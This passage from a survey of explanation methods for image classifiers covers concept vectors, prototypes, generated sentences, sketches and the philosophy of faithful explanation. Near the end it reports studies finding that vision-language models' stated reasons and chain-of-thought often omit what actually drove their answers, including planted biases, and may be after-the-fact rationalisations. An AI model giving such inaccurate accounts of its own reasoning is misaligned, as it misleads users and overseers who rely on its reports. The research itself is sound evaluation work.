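Many of TCAV's results for two Google networks were unsurprising. Red was relevant to "fire engine", and the concept of a Siberian husky was relevant to "dogsled". Other results revealed something about the training images. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and arms were more relevant to "dumbbell" than the other concepts were, a result TCAV produced with only 30 pictures of each concept.

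The user names the concept, but the direction depends on whatever the example pictures share. Kim and colleagues made a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were all pinstripes, which Kim's team connected with the suits and ties that CEOs wear. A high score for "CEO" might therefore mean only that a network responds to suits. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by making each direction from cut-out pieces of photographs, such as a bird's beak, instead of whole photographs. The average similarity between a direction and new examples of its concept was 0.68 with the pieces and 0.59 with whole photographs. Cutting out the beak removes the background but does not separate the beak's colour from its shape.

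Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they could determine approximately what the networks relied on. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the set with different shares of wrong captions. Then they removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy without them. The networks had relied mainly on the picture for cabs, regardless of the share of wrong captions, but sometimes on the picture and sometimes on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern.

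They then showed heatmaps from two of these networks to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers' ratings correctly identified which was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is worrying for the view that location is enough, because a caption has its own region of the image, just like a hospital's name on an X-ray. But the experiment covered only two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. TCAV calculated the right answer where people misread heatmaps, but no participants saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would understand them.

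Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4. For level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores. For level 1, aneurysms had a fairly high score, although doctors associate them with a higher level, and the network often graded level 1 as level 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight at level 1. She could say this because the explanation used a term from her own work. A highlighted patch of the retina would have left her to guess which of several signs the network had responded to.

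### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of. An engineer who doesn't suspect that the classifier relies on snow will not collect the pictures of snow needed to test for it. CRAFT looks for concepts in the network's activations, and people interpret them afterwards.

It starts with the images that the classifier assigned to a class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain the classifier and not the labels. It cuts these images into patches, enlarges each patch to full size, and records its activations at a late layer. The activations form a table A with one row per patch. CRAFT then looks for two smaller tables with no negative values whose product is close to A:

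A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a pattern of activations that recurs across patches, and each row of U lists how much of every pattern a patch contains. For example, take a layer with three activations and two patterns, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A patch with activations (4, 3, 3) contains two units of one pattern and one unit of the other:

2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3)

Because no values are negative, patterns cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. CRAFT shows a person what a pattern is by displaying the image patches that contain the most of it.

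The patterns people find easiest to recognise may not be the ones the network uses, so CRAFT measures their importance separately. It multiplies the amount of each pattern by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network on the result and repeats this many times. A pattern is important if the class score still varies a lot when only that pattern's amount changes. When Fel and colleagues removed patterns starting with the most important, the class score fell faster with CRAFT's ranking than with one based on TCAV's sensitivities. CRAFT then uses an attribution method, such as Grad-CAM, to trace the amount of each pattern back to the pixels. For "chain saw", the viewer gets a separate heatmap for each pattern instead of one for the whole class. Fel and colleagues interpreted the patterns as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

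Some patterns mix several things, because late layers merge whatever belongs to the same class. For these, CRAFT takes the 10% of patches where the pattern is strongest and repeats the procedure at an earlier layer. To test whether people find the patterns coherent, Fel and colleagues showed them five patches, four with the same pattern and one with a different pattern from the same class, and asked them to find the odd one out. Machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the finer patterns from the earlier layer, these figures rose to 75% and 67%, although the rise for experts was small enough to be due to chance.

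Concept Relevance Propagation, another method that needs no labels, treats each feature map of a layer as a concept. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, object that a feature map need not correspond to something a person would recognise. For instance, a single map may respond to both cat faces and car bonnets, and its pictures would then give a viewer no single idea of what it detects.

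### Whether "what" was the missing part

CRAFT did not help people predict the classifier's output on the fox images, although it supplied the information that Colin and colleagues thought the heatmaps lacked.

Fel and colleagues also tested ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activations and presents each group as a concept. Its utility was 1.15 for the wolves, 1.05 for the leaves and 0.78 for the foxes. Grad-CAM, which shows only location, did better on all three. So explaining a classifier through concepts helps only if the concepts are the right ones and people can interpret them. For the wolves, people did best when they saw CRAFT's patterns along with their locations, which suggests that showing what the classifier picked up works better with location than without it.

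The detailed fox results are also discouraging. People who studied the foxes without any explanation predicted the network's answers correctly between 59% and 62% of the time. With CRAFT, accuracy fell from 56.5% in the first round to about chance level by the last, and with ACE it stayed between 46% and 48%. Some of these differences may be random, but there is no sign that people were learning to use the concepts.

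One possible reason is that CRAFT finds a separate set of patterns for each class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe a photograph of basketball that a network labelled "volleyball". For each of the two classes, CRAFT found a pattern that looks like a floor, but it didn't show whether the two patterns were the same. Someone comparing two foxes might likewise see two sets of ears and not know whether the network treated the ears differently.

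FaCT, the classifier that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built, uses one list of concepts for all classes. At a chosen layer, it rewrites the activations as a combination of a few patterns from a list of 8,192 or 16,384, and calculates the class scores from the rewritten version alone. Its layers are of a special type whose output is always a weighted sum of its input, with weights that depend on the image. As a result, the contributions of the concepts add up exactly to the class score:

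score of a class = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

Adding the concepts lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points. For the basketball photograph, FaCT showed that concepts such as a ball, jerseys and limbs had raised the scores of both sports, while others had raised only one. This is a contrastive explanation in terms of concepts, and it might be what people needed for the foxes. But that is a guess, because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict what the classifier would do.

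### Likeness to a stored patch

Prototypes can also explain what a classifier picked up, without putting it into words. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known example, ProtoPNet. Rudin, a coauthor, recommends readable classifiers of this kind in place of post hoc explanations.

ProtoPNet turns an image into a grid of cells, each with a list of numbers. Every class has several prototypes, and each prototype is a list of the same length taken from a cell of a training image. The network compares a prototype with every cell of the new image and keeps the closest match. The smaller the distance between the two lists, the higher the similarity. The class score is then a weighted sum of the similarities. Suppose "electric guitar" has one prototype showing a neck and another showing a pickup, and a new image matches them with similarities of 3 and 1. With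 weights of 1.2 and 1, these prototypes contribute

1.2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4.6

to the score. A viewer sees each stored patch beside the matching part of the new image, along with these numbers.

The sum is exactly what the network calculated, but a person can still misread the matches behind it, because the network compares lists of numbers rather than pictures. Someone who sees two guitar necks side by side will assume that the network matched them because both are necks, but it may have matched their gloss or the dark background behind them. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that deliberately altered images, and even the faint artefacts of JPEG compression, could lead ProtoPNet to matches that made no sense to a person. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite this among their reasons for doubting that such explanations are faithful.

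This does not mean that prototypes usually mislead people. Images altered to fool a network are not typical, and a network trained on more varied images might ignore compression. But a person cannot tell from two similar patches whether the match is normal or strange.

### Reading a concept from its pictures

CRAFT has the same difficulty. It produces patches and numbers, but people chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants" for the patterns. Someone else might have called the astronaut's pattern "baggy white cloth", which would explain the label "shovel" much less well.

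FaCT provides a small example of such a disagreement. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe one concept in the basketball photograph as a person with a shirt and another as limbs. They also ran a program that names concepts automatically and picked the best of its three suggestions for each, which were "rugby" for the person with a shirt and "flexible" for the limbs. The pictures are the same under either name, but a viewer who reads "rugby" will probably think that the network mistook the sport, whereas "person with a shirt" suggests that it responded to something all these sports share.

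One remedy is to generate an image meant to show only the concept. A program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. The result should contain little besides what the network responds to, while a photograph of a dog also contains grass and sky. Kim and colleagues made such images to check their concept directions, and Fel and colleagues show them beside CRAFT's patches.

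Two experiments tested whether people can learn from synthetic images what a part of a network responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate a feature map, either synthetic ones or, as a baseline, photographs. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right about 80% of the time with the synthetic images and about 90% of the time with the photographs.

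A person may be able to choose correctly between two photographs without knowing which property the feature map responds to. If every example shows a dog outdoors, they can pick the photograph of a dog outdoors and be right whether the feature map responds to fur, ears or grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants had to say which of two square areas of a photograph would change the activation more when covered. They were right a little under 70% of the time with synthetic images as examples, compared with about 60% with no examples. Example photographs helped about as much as synthetic images.

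The contrast between the two experiments suggests that people easily learn which images go with a concept but find it much harder to learn which property of those images counts. The tasks differ in other ways, though, and guessing where covering a square would matter is probably hard even for someone who understands the concept. Both experiments also concern single parts of a network, not the class it outputs.

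### What people did in the newer studies

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked volunteers to judge concepts directly and received 38 complete responses. Each participant rated 46 sets of images from 1 to 5 on how well each set showed one understandable concept. Most of the sets came from FaCT, at an early and a late layer, and the rest showed the network's ordinary channels (feature maps) for comparison. Participants found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the channels at both layers.

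Some participants saw only the ten images that activated a concept most, while others also saw which pixels had activated it. In an example from the participants' instructions, the highlighted pixels cover only part of the black area, which rules out the colour black, the concept the images first suggest. Highlighting raised ratings most for simple early-layer concepts, by about half a point on average and by 2.5 points for an upward curve. However, the plotted comparison includes only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Concepts chosen for their low ratings would tend to score somewhat higher with a second group of raters anyway, so part of the improvement may not come from the highlighting.

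ConEx starts with named concepts. A language model lists visual attributes that should distinguish a class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and another program finds them in photographs. The method drops attributes that are rare or cover too little of the object, then finds a direction in the network's activations for each of the rest. Most people can understand the resulting explanations immediately, but the language model's list is unlikely to include a watermark or a patch of snow. CRAFT could at least find such a pattern in the activations.

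ConEx measures how much a concept mattered in a photograph by setting the pixels in the concept's region to zero and recording how far the probability of the class falls. Like LIME's grey patches, this method cannot separate the effect of colour from that of shape. For a concept described as "yellow beak", the measurement shows only that something about the beak mattered, even though the description suggests that the colour did.

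Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx, ACE and a third method, MCD, with 58 participants. Each participant saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates from the same class, each shown through ten typical examples. Participants also said whether they recognised each concept and, if so, described it in one or two words.

| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
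|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the highlighted concept | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of a concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Agreement between descriptions is particularly useful, because a concept that everyone describes differently can hardly explain anything. ConEx did best on all three measures, though the photographs came from only five classes. Participants could choose up to three candidates, and the paper doesn't explain how answers with more than one choice were scored, so it is hard to say how well participants would have done by guessing.

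In a separate study, participants gave ConEx's lists of concepts 8.5 out of 10 for how well they corresponded to the class. A high rating is expected, because a language model selected the concepts to describe that class. The rating measures plausibility, and it would have been the same if the classifier had used none of the concepts.

Neither FaCT's participants nor ConEx's had to predict a classifier's output or say why it had chosen a class. Someone could match every yellow beak correctly and still not know how much, if at all, the beak raised the score for "hornbill". On this view, people must recognise a concept to use it, but recognising it is not enough. Sixt and colleagues' participants studied concepts and then judged which features were relevant less accurately than if they had guessed. The best evidence that concepts can help people predict a classifier's output comes from CRAFT's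 experiment with wolf images, where participants who saw the concepts then predicted it almost perfectly.

The concepts a network depends on may also not be ones people can recognise. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that some of FaCT's concepts got low ratings, and don't know whether a network without such concepts could be as accurate. When they deleted concepts at an early layer in order of contribution, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The researchers suspect that these few concepts, which were active in every image, represent a kind of average that the network needs to rebuild its activations. If so, they contribute to every class score but don't correspond to anything a person could recognise, such as a stripe, a beak or a patch of dirt.

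## Understanding the classifier or understanding the class

The four views so far treat the classifier as the thing to understand. But someone who asks why a photograph got the label "western grebe" may want to know about grebes, and a field guide would help them more than a list of the classifier's concepts. Researchers have built explanations for both purposes, and experiments that seem to test one kind of understanding sometimes measure the other.

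### Sentences about birds

Hendricks and colleagues wanted their explanations of bird classifications to fit both the photograph and the species, whereas a description need only fit the photograph and a definition only the species. One definition of the downy woodpecker in their experiments includes a red spot on the head, which many of these birds have but one in the paper's photographs lacks. For the western grebe, they want an explanation like "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye", in which the red eye rules out the Laysan albatross.

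Their generator writes a sentence one word at a time. It receives the words so far, the species that the classifier predicted, and 8,192 numbers that the classifier computed from the photograph just before its class scores. Training combines two aims:

loss = −log p(human description | photograph, species) − λ × expected reward

The first term trains the generator to give a high probability to the words a person used to describe that photograph. The reward is the probability that a separate program gives to the right species when its only input is a sentence produced by the generator, and λ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the program gives "western grebe" a probability of 0.1 for a sentence that mentions a white neck and a black back, and 0.6 for a sentence that includes the red eye. Training then pushes the generator towards the sentence with the red eye six times as strongly.

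The program identified the species from 22% of people's own descriptions and 59% of the system's sentences, but the system's training had rewarded it for writing sentences that made the species identifiable. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked five versions of the system on 91 photographs by how well their sentences explained the classification.

| Version | Sees the photograph | Gets the species | Trained with the reward | Mean rank (1 is best, 5 is worst) |
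|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.78 |
| Definition | No | Yes | No | 2.92 |
| Without the reward | Yes | Yes | No | 2.97 |
| Description | Yes | No | No | 3.11 |
| Without the species | Yes | No | Yes | 3.22 |

The differences are small, but every version that was given the species did better than those that were not. The definitions came second even though their generator never saw the photograph. The paper's text puts the descriptions second, which contradicts its own figures. The bird watchers could judge the sentences from their knowledge of birds, and nobody asked them what the classifier had used.

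The generator's sentences may not report the classifier's reasons. The generator starts from numbers that the classifier computed, which gives some reason to hope that the sentences do, but it does not receive the weights that the classifier's last layer applies to those numbers to compute the class score. It learns what to mention from people's descriptions and from the reward.

Hendricks and colleagues also gave the generator the wrong species. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", it described "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head". The photograph does not contain these colours, so the classifier cannot have relied on them. The photograph did have some influence, because for a Baltimore oriole with the same wrong label, the generator chose red and yellow, which are close to the bird's orange. Still, if the classifier mistakes one species for another,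 the generator may describe the wrong species and make the mistake look justified.

Three of the original researchers returned to this problem in *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018). The paper acknowledges that such generators may mention features that are typical of the class but not in the image. Its system generates 100 candidate sentences and splits each into phrases such as "red beak". One program finds the image region that best matches each phrase, and another scores how well the phrases fit their regions. The researchers trained the scoring program on true sentences paired with altered ones, in which a "yellow belly" might have become a "yellow beak". The system discards sentences that read badly and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest.

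This makes a sentence less likely to mention a red belly that isn't in the photograph. But the check compares the sentence only with the photograph, not with the classifier, so a sentence that mentions a red beak could pass even if the classifier did not use the beak. The researchers accept this and describe their aim as rationalisation (an account of the evidence for a decision) rather than introspection.

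### Heatmaps as teaching material

A heatmap can explain the class even though it comes from the classifier's calculations. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) wanted to teach people to recognise five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina and three handwritten Chinese characters. They trained a network on each set of images and made heatmaps with Class Activation Mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM.

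The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, about 40 for each combination of teaching method and subject. They saw 20 teaching images one at a time, guessing the class of each and then seeing the right answer. Some workers also saw the heatmap, which alternated with the image every half second. All the workers then classified 20 new images in a test without feedback.

The researchers also compared ways of choosing the teaching images. An existing method picks images that should rule out wrong ideas about the classes. Their own method, EXPLAIN, also gives weight to typical images and heatmaps that are easy to read. It estimates how hard a heatmap is to read by averaging −e log e over its pixels, where e is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. A pixel at 0 or 1 adds nothing, while a pixel at 0.5 adds about 0.35, so the method favours heatmaps with sharp patches over those with a diffuse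 glow.

| Correct on the test | Butterflies | Eye scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, no heatmap | 65.20% | 51.05% | 47.05% |
| Random images with heatmaps | 67.31% | 62.58% | 58.90% |
| Existing selection method, no heatmap | 65.00% | 64.63% | 51.91% |
| EXPLAIN, with heatmaps | 68.33% | 72.38% | 46.35% |

The rows with random images isolate the effect of the heatmaps, which added about 12 points for the eye scans and the characters. The gain of two points for butterflies could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. EXPLAIN did badly on the characters, apparently because its fourth image was an odd example that nearly everyone got wrong. The researchers then had people group the characters by appearance and rated the heatmaps by hand. When EXPLAIN used this information to select the images, learners scored 65.44%.

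Heatmaps can therefore help people learn a class, and this is better evidence of that than the bird-teaching experiment by Goyal and colleagues. But it doesn't show that anyone understood the network. The test compared people's answers with the true labels, not with the network's answers. The heatmaps also explained the score of the true class, even for images where the network might have scored another class higher. Mac Aodha and colleagues mention that an expert could mark the informative regions by hand. That would take longer but would probably teach at least as well, and the learners would then have no classifier to understand.

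A good test result doesn't even show that the heatmaps were faithful. A hand-drawn map that misrepresents the network could still teach learners to recognize the disease well. If every scan of one disease had come from a clinic that stamps its images, a faithful heatmap might highlight the stamp. Learners would then do well on test images from the same clinic by using the network's shortcut, without learning anything about the retina.

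### Sketches of what the classifier saw

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) replace the heatmap with a line drawing in *SketchXplain*. They argue that heatmaps show people where to look but not why that place matters, and that a few well-chosen strokes can convey a frown or a raised eyebrow at a glance.

For faces, the system first scores concepts, which are movements such as "inner brow raised" or "jaw dropped", and combines these scores into a label such as "surprised". It makes a Grad-CAM heatmap for each movement and merges the heatmaps, giving more weight to the movements that mattered more for the label. A separate program turns the photograph into a detailed line drawing, and the merged heatmap fades the lines that lie in unimportant places. The system places 24 short curves along the remaining lines, then adjusts them over 1,000 steps to minimise

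loss = −similarity to the photograph − 0.1 × similarity to the label + 0.01 × curvature

The similarities come from CLIP, a network that converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a program can compare a sketch with a word. The label can change which sketch wins. Suppose two sketches are equally smooth. One has a similarity of 0.80 to the photograph and 0.20 to "happy", and the other 0.79 and 0.35. Leaving out the curvature, their losses are

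−0.80 − 0.1 × 0.20 = −0.820  and  −0.79 − 0.1 × 0.35 = −0.825

so the system prefers the sketch that looks happier, although it is slightly less like the photograph. The researchers switch the label term off for the last 30% of the steps to bring back detail. Until then, it pulls the drawing towards what a happy face generally looks like, much as the species label pulled the bird sentences towards a typical painted bunting.

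In the first study, 19 people described aloud what they saw in different pictures of the same faces. Several praised the sketches for showing wrinkles they had missed in the photograph. For the second study, Zhang and colleagues recruited 466 people, and 176 passed a screening test. Each person saw 72 pictures, most of them for 33 to 167 milliseconds. After each picture, they named the expression and up to three facial movements. The pictures included sketches, plain outlines, heatmaps without the face underneath and the original photographs.

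At 33 milliseconds, people matched the classifier's label more often with the sketch than with the photograph. With more time, they did best with the photograph. They did worst with the heatmaps, as one would expect, since these showed only coloured blobs on a blank background. At all but the shortest exposure, people also recalled the relevant movements better from the sketches than from the outlines or heatmaps.

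However, the plain outlines, which a program traces from the face without using the classifier, also beat the photographs at 33 milliseconds. Matching the classifier's label in this study therefore requires no knowledge of the classifier. Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they asked people which expression the picture conveyed, not what the classifier would have predicted, and they distinguish this from a test of simulatability.

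They also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, using asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a large diameter as the concepts. They dropped the label term for this test because CLIP's training had not included medical images. Ten people without clinical training each judged 15 to 20 lesions, with the drawings laid over the photographs. One said that the broken lines helped confirm an irregular border, while another found the sketches slower to take in than a simple contour. The paper concludes that the sketches supported lay diagnosis better than the alternatives, but it bases this on the ten participants' comments and reports no figures for how often their judgements were right.

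Zhang and colleagues say that the sketching adds "extra pathways to rationalize beyond the scope of the original prediction model", so it does not trace the classifier's mechanism. They still call the sketches faithful, by which they mean consistent with the input image and the prediction. A sketch could be faithful in that sense and still show a smile that the classifier never used.

The heatmaps do give the sketches some connection with the classifier, since the finished sketches resembled the heatmap-weighted lines more than the other drawings did. But CLIP measured that resemblance, and this kind of evidence has a known weakness. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) points out that a phrase can match an image closely in CLIP's terms without describing anything that drove the prediction. Its method uses a CLIP-like model only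 to connect words with images. It then measures how strongly each described concept influences the classifier's prediction, much as TCAV does with the direction for stripes.

### Whether a good classifier closes the gap

Understanding a classifier may not be enough to understand the class it recognises. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation of what a network relies on to recognise a disease need not reveal what the disease looks like, however good the network and the explanation are.

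They describe a chain with three links: the phenomenon, the model trained to predict it, and the explanation of the model. Reliability compares the model's predictions with the phenomenon's outcomes. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the phenomenon's causes and mechanisms, so the two together cannot establish a claim about how it works.

Their first case is a study by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Heatmaps highlighted the edges of the images and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, among other regions. The heatmaps correctly showed what the networks relied on, since swapping the side marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers helped the networks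 tell positive images from negative ones because the two groups came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

The heatmaps coloured the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung. Someone who knew what radiologists look for and where the images came from could tell that only the cloudiness was a sign of disease. They could also distinguish two possible explanations of a correct positive diagnosis. For example, the network might have relied only on the marker, while the patient's lungs also showed signs of the disease.

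| Explanation | True of the classifier | True of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| The side marker raised the score | Yes | No |
| The lower lung is cloudy | No | Yes |

A medical student would learn something useful from the explanation about the lung. An engineer given only that explanation would deploy a faulty network. The network's answer was correct in this case, so checking the label would not have warned either of them.

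Testing at new hospitals exposed the shortcut, but a network could pass every such test and still be unsafe to learn from. Suppose, as in Oh and Jin's second case, that the network relies on how technicians position sick patients, and that this positioning accompanies the disease in every hospital anyone can test. A network that relies on the lungs would give identical answers, so no test on those hospitals could distinguish the two. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish them, but those hospitals have no such patients. Someone would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and to do either they would already need to know something about the disease.

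In their third case, which involves no shortcut, two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one works in the same way as the phenomenon. Similarly, a program can decide whether a number is even by checking its last digit. The program is never wrong, and a faithful explanation of it would identify the last digit as what determines its answer. But a number is even because it is divisible by two, and the last digit reveals this only because people write numbers in base ten.

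Oh and Jin also consider building the right structure into the model, for example by allowing only models consistent with known causes. They accept that a faithful explanation of such a model could describe the phenomenon correctly. But the researchers would have put that knowledge into the model, so they would not have discovered it through the explanation.

Their argument is convincing for diseases and other things whose mechanisms people are still trying to discover. It matters less for electric guitars, because people decide what counts as one and already know the answer. Even in such cases, viewers use outside knowledge, as the students in LIME's study did when they recognised that snow is not part of a wolf.

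Oh and Jin also think that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, provided that other evidence or theory makes them worth investigating. For instance, if heatmaps for the leaf classifier highlight the veins, a botanist has a reason to compare the veins of the two families to see whether they differ.

### Reasons that a model gives for its own answer

Hendricks and colleagues needed a second network to write their explanations. A large multimodal model, which takes images and text and replies in text, can classify a photograph and give its reasons in the same reply. Readers may be too quick to treat those reasons as introspection because the same model produces both.

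In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four such models classify photographs of pets, flowers, textures and everyday objects after seeing one or five labelled examples of each class. The models gave either the label alone or the label with an explanation in one of four formats, ranging from a short justification to statements in formal logic. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the most formal kind, a drop of about 15 answers out of the 416 trials in each condition.

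Another model graded the explanations on nine scales, such as whether every claim was visible in the image and whether the features set the class apart. Explanations that named distinguishing features tended to accompany correct answers. One would expect this if the explanations were justifications, because it is hard to find features in a picture of a beagle that support the answer "pug". The grader was given the photograph, the answer and the explanation, but no information about what had driven the answer.

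To find out whether a model's stated reason influenced its answer, researchers have to change the image. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) treat the stated reason as a hypothesis. If a model says it based its answer on an umbrella, their system edits out the umbrella and checks whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly. They found substantial gaps between the reasons models gave and what influenced their answers, though they tested only 120 examples.

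*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a related test to more than 5,000 pairs of images and eight models. The tasks are close to classification, since the models choose from a fixed list of three or four answers. An editing program removes one object from each photograph, and the test measures how far the probabilities of the answers move:

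shift = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in probability

If the probabilities of three answers change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3. Another model checks whether the explanation mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention objects with a large effect more often than objects with a small one. The score is the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object.

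| Average correlation over eight models | Questions about photographs | Judging a statement against a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the answer | 0.303 | 0.264 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 0.200 | 0.129 |

These correlations are weak. The models sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the answer a lot, and mentioned objects that made little difference. Mistakes in the method probably lower the scores somewhat. In a check of 141 examples, people judged the edit and its description correct in 88% and the detection of mentions correct in 92%. The editing itself was not the main cause of the shifts. In a check with one model, redrawing the picture without removing anything moved the probabilities by 0.035 on average, while removing an object moved them by 0.096.

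Surprisingly, all eight models' explanations did better on both tasks when they came after the answer, when the explanation could be a rationalization of a choice already made. But even a positive correlation doesn't prove introspection, because an object that matters to a question is likely both to affect the answer and to come up in any sensible discussion of the picture. A person who explained the model's answer without knowing anything about the model might also get a positive score.

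A planted hint is a stricter test, because a person justifying the answer from the picture would have no reason to mention it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models' written reasoning rarely mentions subtle biases in the image, compared with explicit ones in the text, even when the models are specialised for reasoning. Users of an image classifier have most reason to worry about subtle image biases, such as the side markers on the X-rays.

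A model that mentions a hint may still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) combined hints in the image with hints in the text, and found that adding a misleading text hint could make models acknowledge hints more often and also commit more of the errors that the hint suggested.

Some researchers try to tie the words more closely to the classifier. *CAuSE* (2025) presents a system that starts each explanation from the classifier's internal state, and reports that it did much better than models simply asked for reasons. It argues that this starting point makes the explanations more faithful. This may well help, but it can't be enough by itself, because Hendricks and colleagues' generator also started from numbers inside the classifier and still described a cliff swallow as having a red belly.

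## Whether an explanation must be true to the classifier

A sentence that describes a cliff swallow as having a red belly is false and cannot be the classifier's reason, so hardly anyone would defend it as an explanation. Most visual explanations are harder to judge because they simplify. LIME's weighted sum matches a network only roughly, and Grad-CAM merges hundreds of feature maps into one picture. Philosophers call explanation factive if its content must be true. Most of the methods described so far would fail that standard if it applied in full, but a looser standard would need a criterion for which falsehoods are acceptable.

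### The case that a post hoc explanation must be wrong

Rudin objects that a post hoc explanation that matched the network completely would be as hard to read as the network itself, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the network on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust it on any given case.

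For Rudin, even close agreement with a classifier's predictions would not be enough. She describes how ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The simple model used race, and the journalists concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The same thing can happen with images. A rule based on overall brightness predicts the outputs of LIME's wolf and husky classifier well on ordinary photographs, but brightness is not the feature the classifier uses. Rudin would call such a rule a summary of predictions instead of an explanation.

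Rudin's two nearly identical heatmaps, for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", illustrate a different fault, incompleteness, which she lists separately. They leave out what the network did with the highlighted pixels, but they could both be true, since the network may have used the same pixels for both scores. This matters for her dilemma because an explanation can leave things out, and so be shorter than the network, without being false. The dilemma applies to explanations meant to stand in for the network, which is how Rudin defines the term, but it doesn't rule out short, true statements about what a network does. For example, "Blurring the spoon lowers the score for 'chocolate sauce'" was true of the network that Fong and Vedaldi tested.

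### Understanding without a true explanation

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that nobody can give a fully true explanation of a deep network's decisions, but draws the opposite conclusion, that researchers should aim for understanding, which does not always require truth. His example is a subway map. It changes the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels to make the subway network easier to understand, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections.

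Philosophers distinguish several kinds of understanding. The wolf and husky classifier from the LIME study can illustrate each kind, as well as merely knowing a reason.

| | What the person has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing why | A true statement of the reason | "It said 'wolf' because of the snow" |
| Understanding-why | The ability to say what would have happened if things had been different | Expects "husky" if someone replaces the snow with dark soil |
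| Objectual understanding | A grasp of a whole system and of how its parts depend on each other | Can trace how filters that match pale areas feed into the score for "wolf" |
| Functional understanding | A grasp of what a system is for and how its outputs go with its inputs | Knows that it sorts animals and that pale ground goes with "wolf", but not how it does this |

Páez uses global warming to distinguish knowing why from understanding-why. Someone may have heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming without knowing how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. Answering such questions requires some grasp of the climate system, so he concludes that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a small scale. To understand why a classifier labeled one photograph "wolf", a person has to grasp at least part of how the classifier works.

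Most philosophers hold that understanding-why is factive. If a man believes that vandals burned down his house, but faulty wiring caused the fire, he does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. Both examples are convincing, and they are compatible because the man is wrong about the cause of the fire, while the errors in Newtonian physics make no practical difference to a bridge. A viewer who thinks the classifier used the wolf's muzzle, when it used the snow, makes the same kind of mistake as the man. Páez mentions philosophers who require only the central claims of an explanation to be true, and their position fits both examples.

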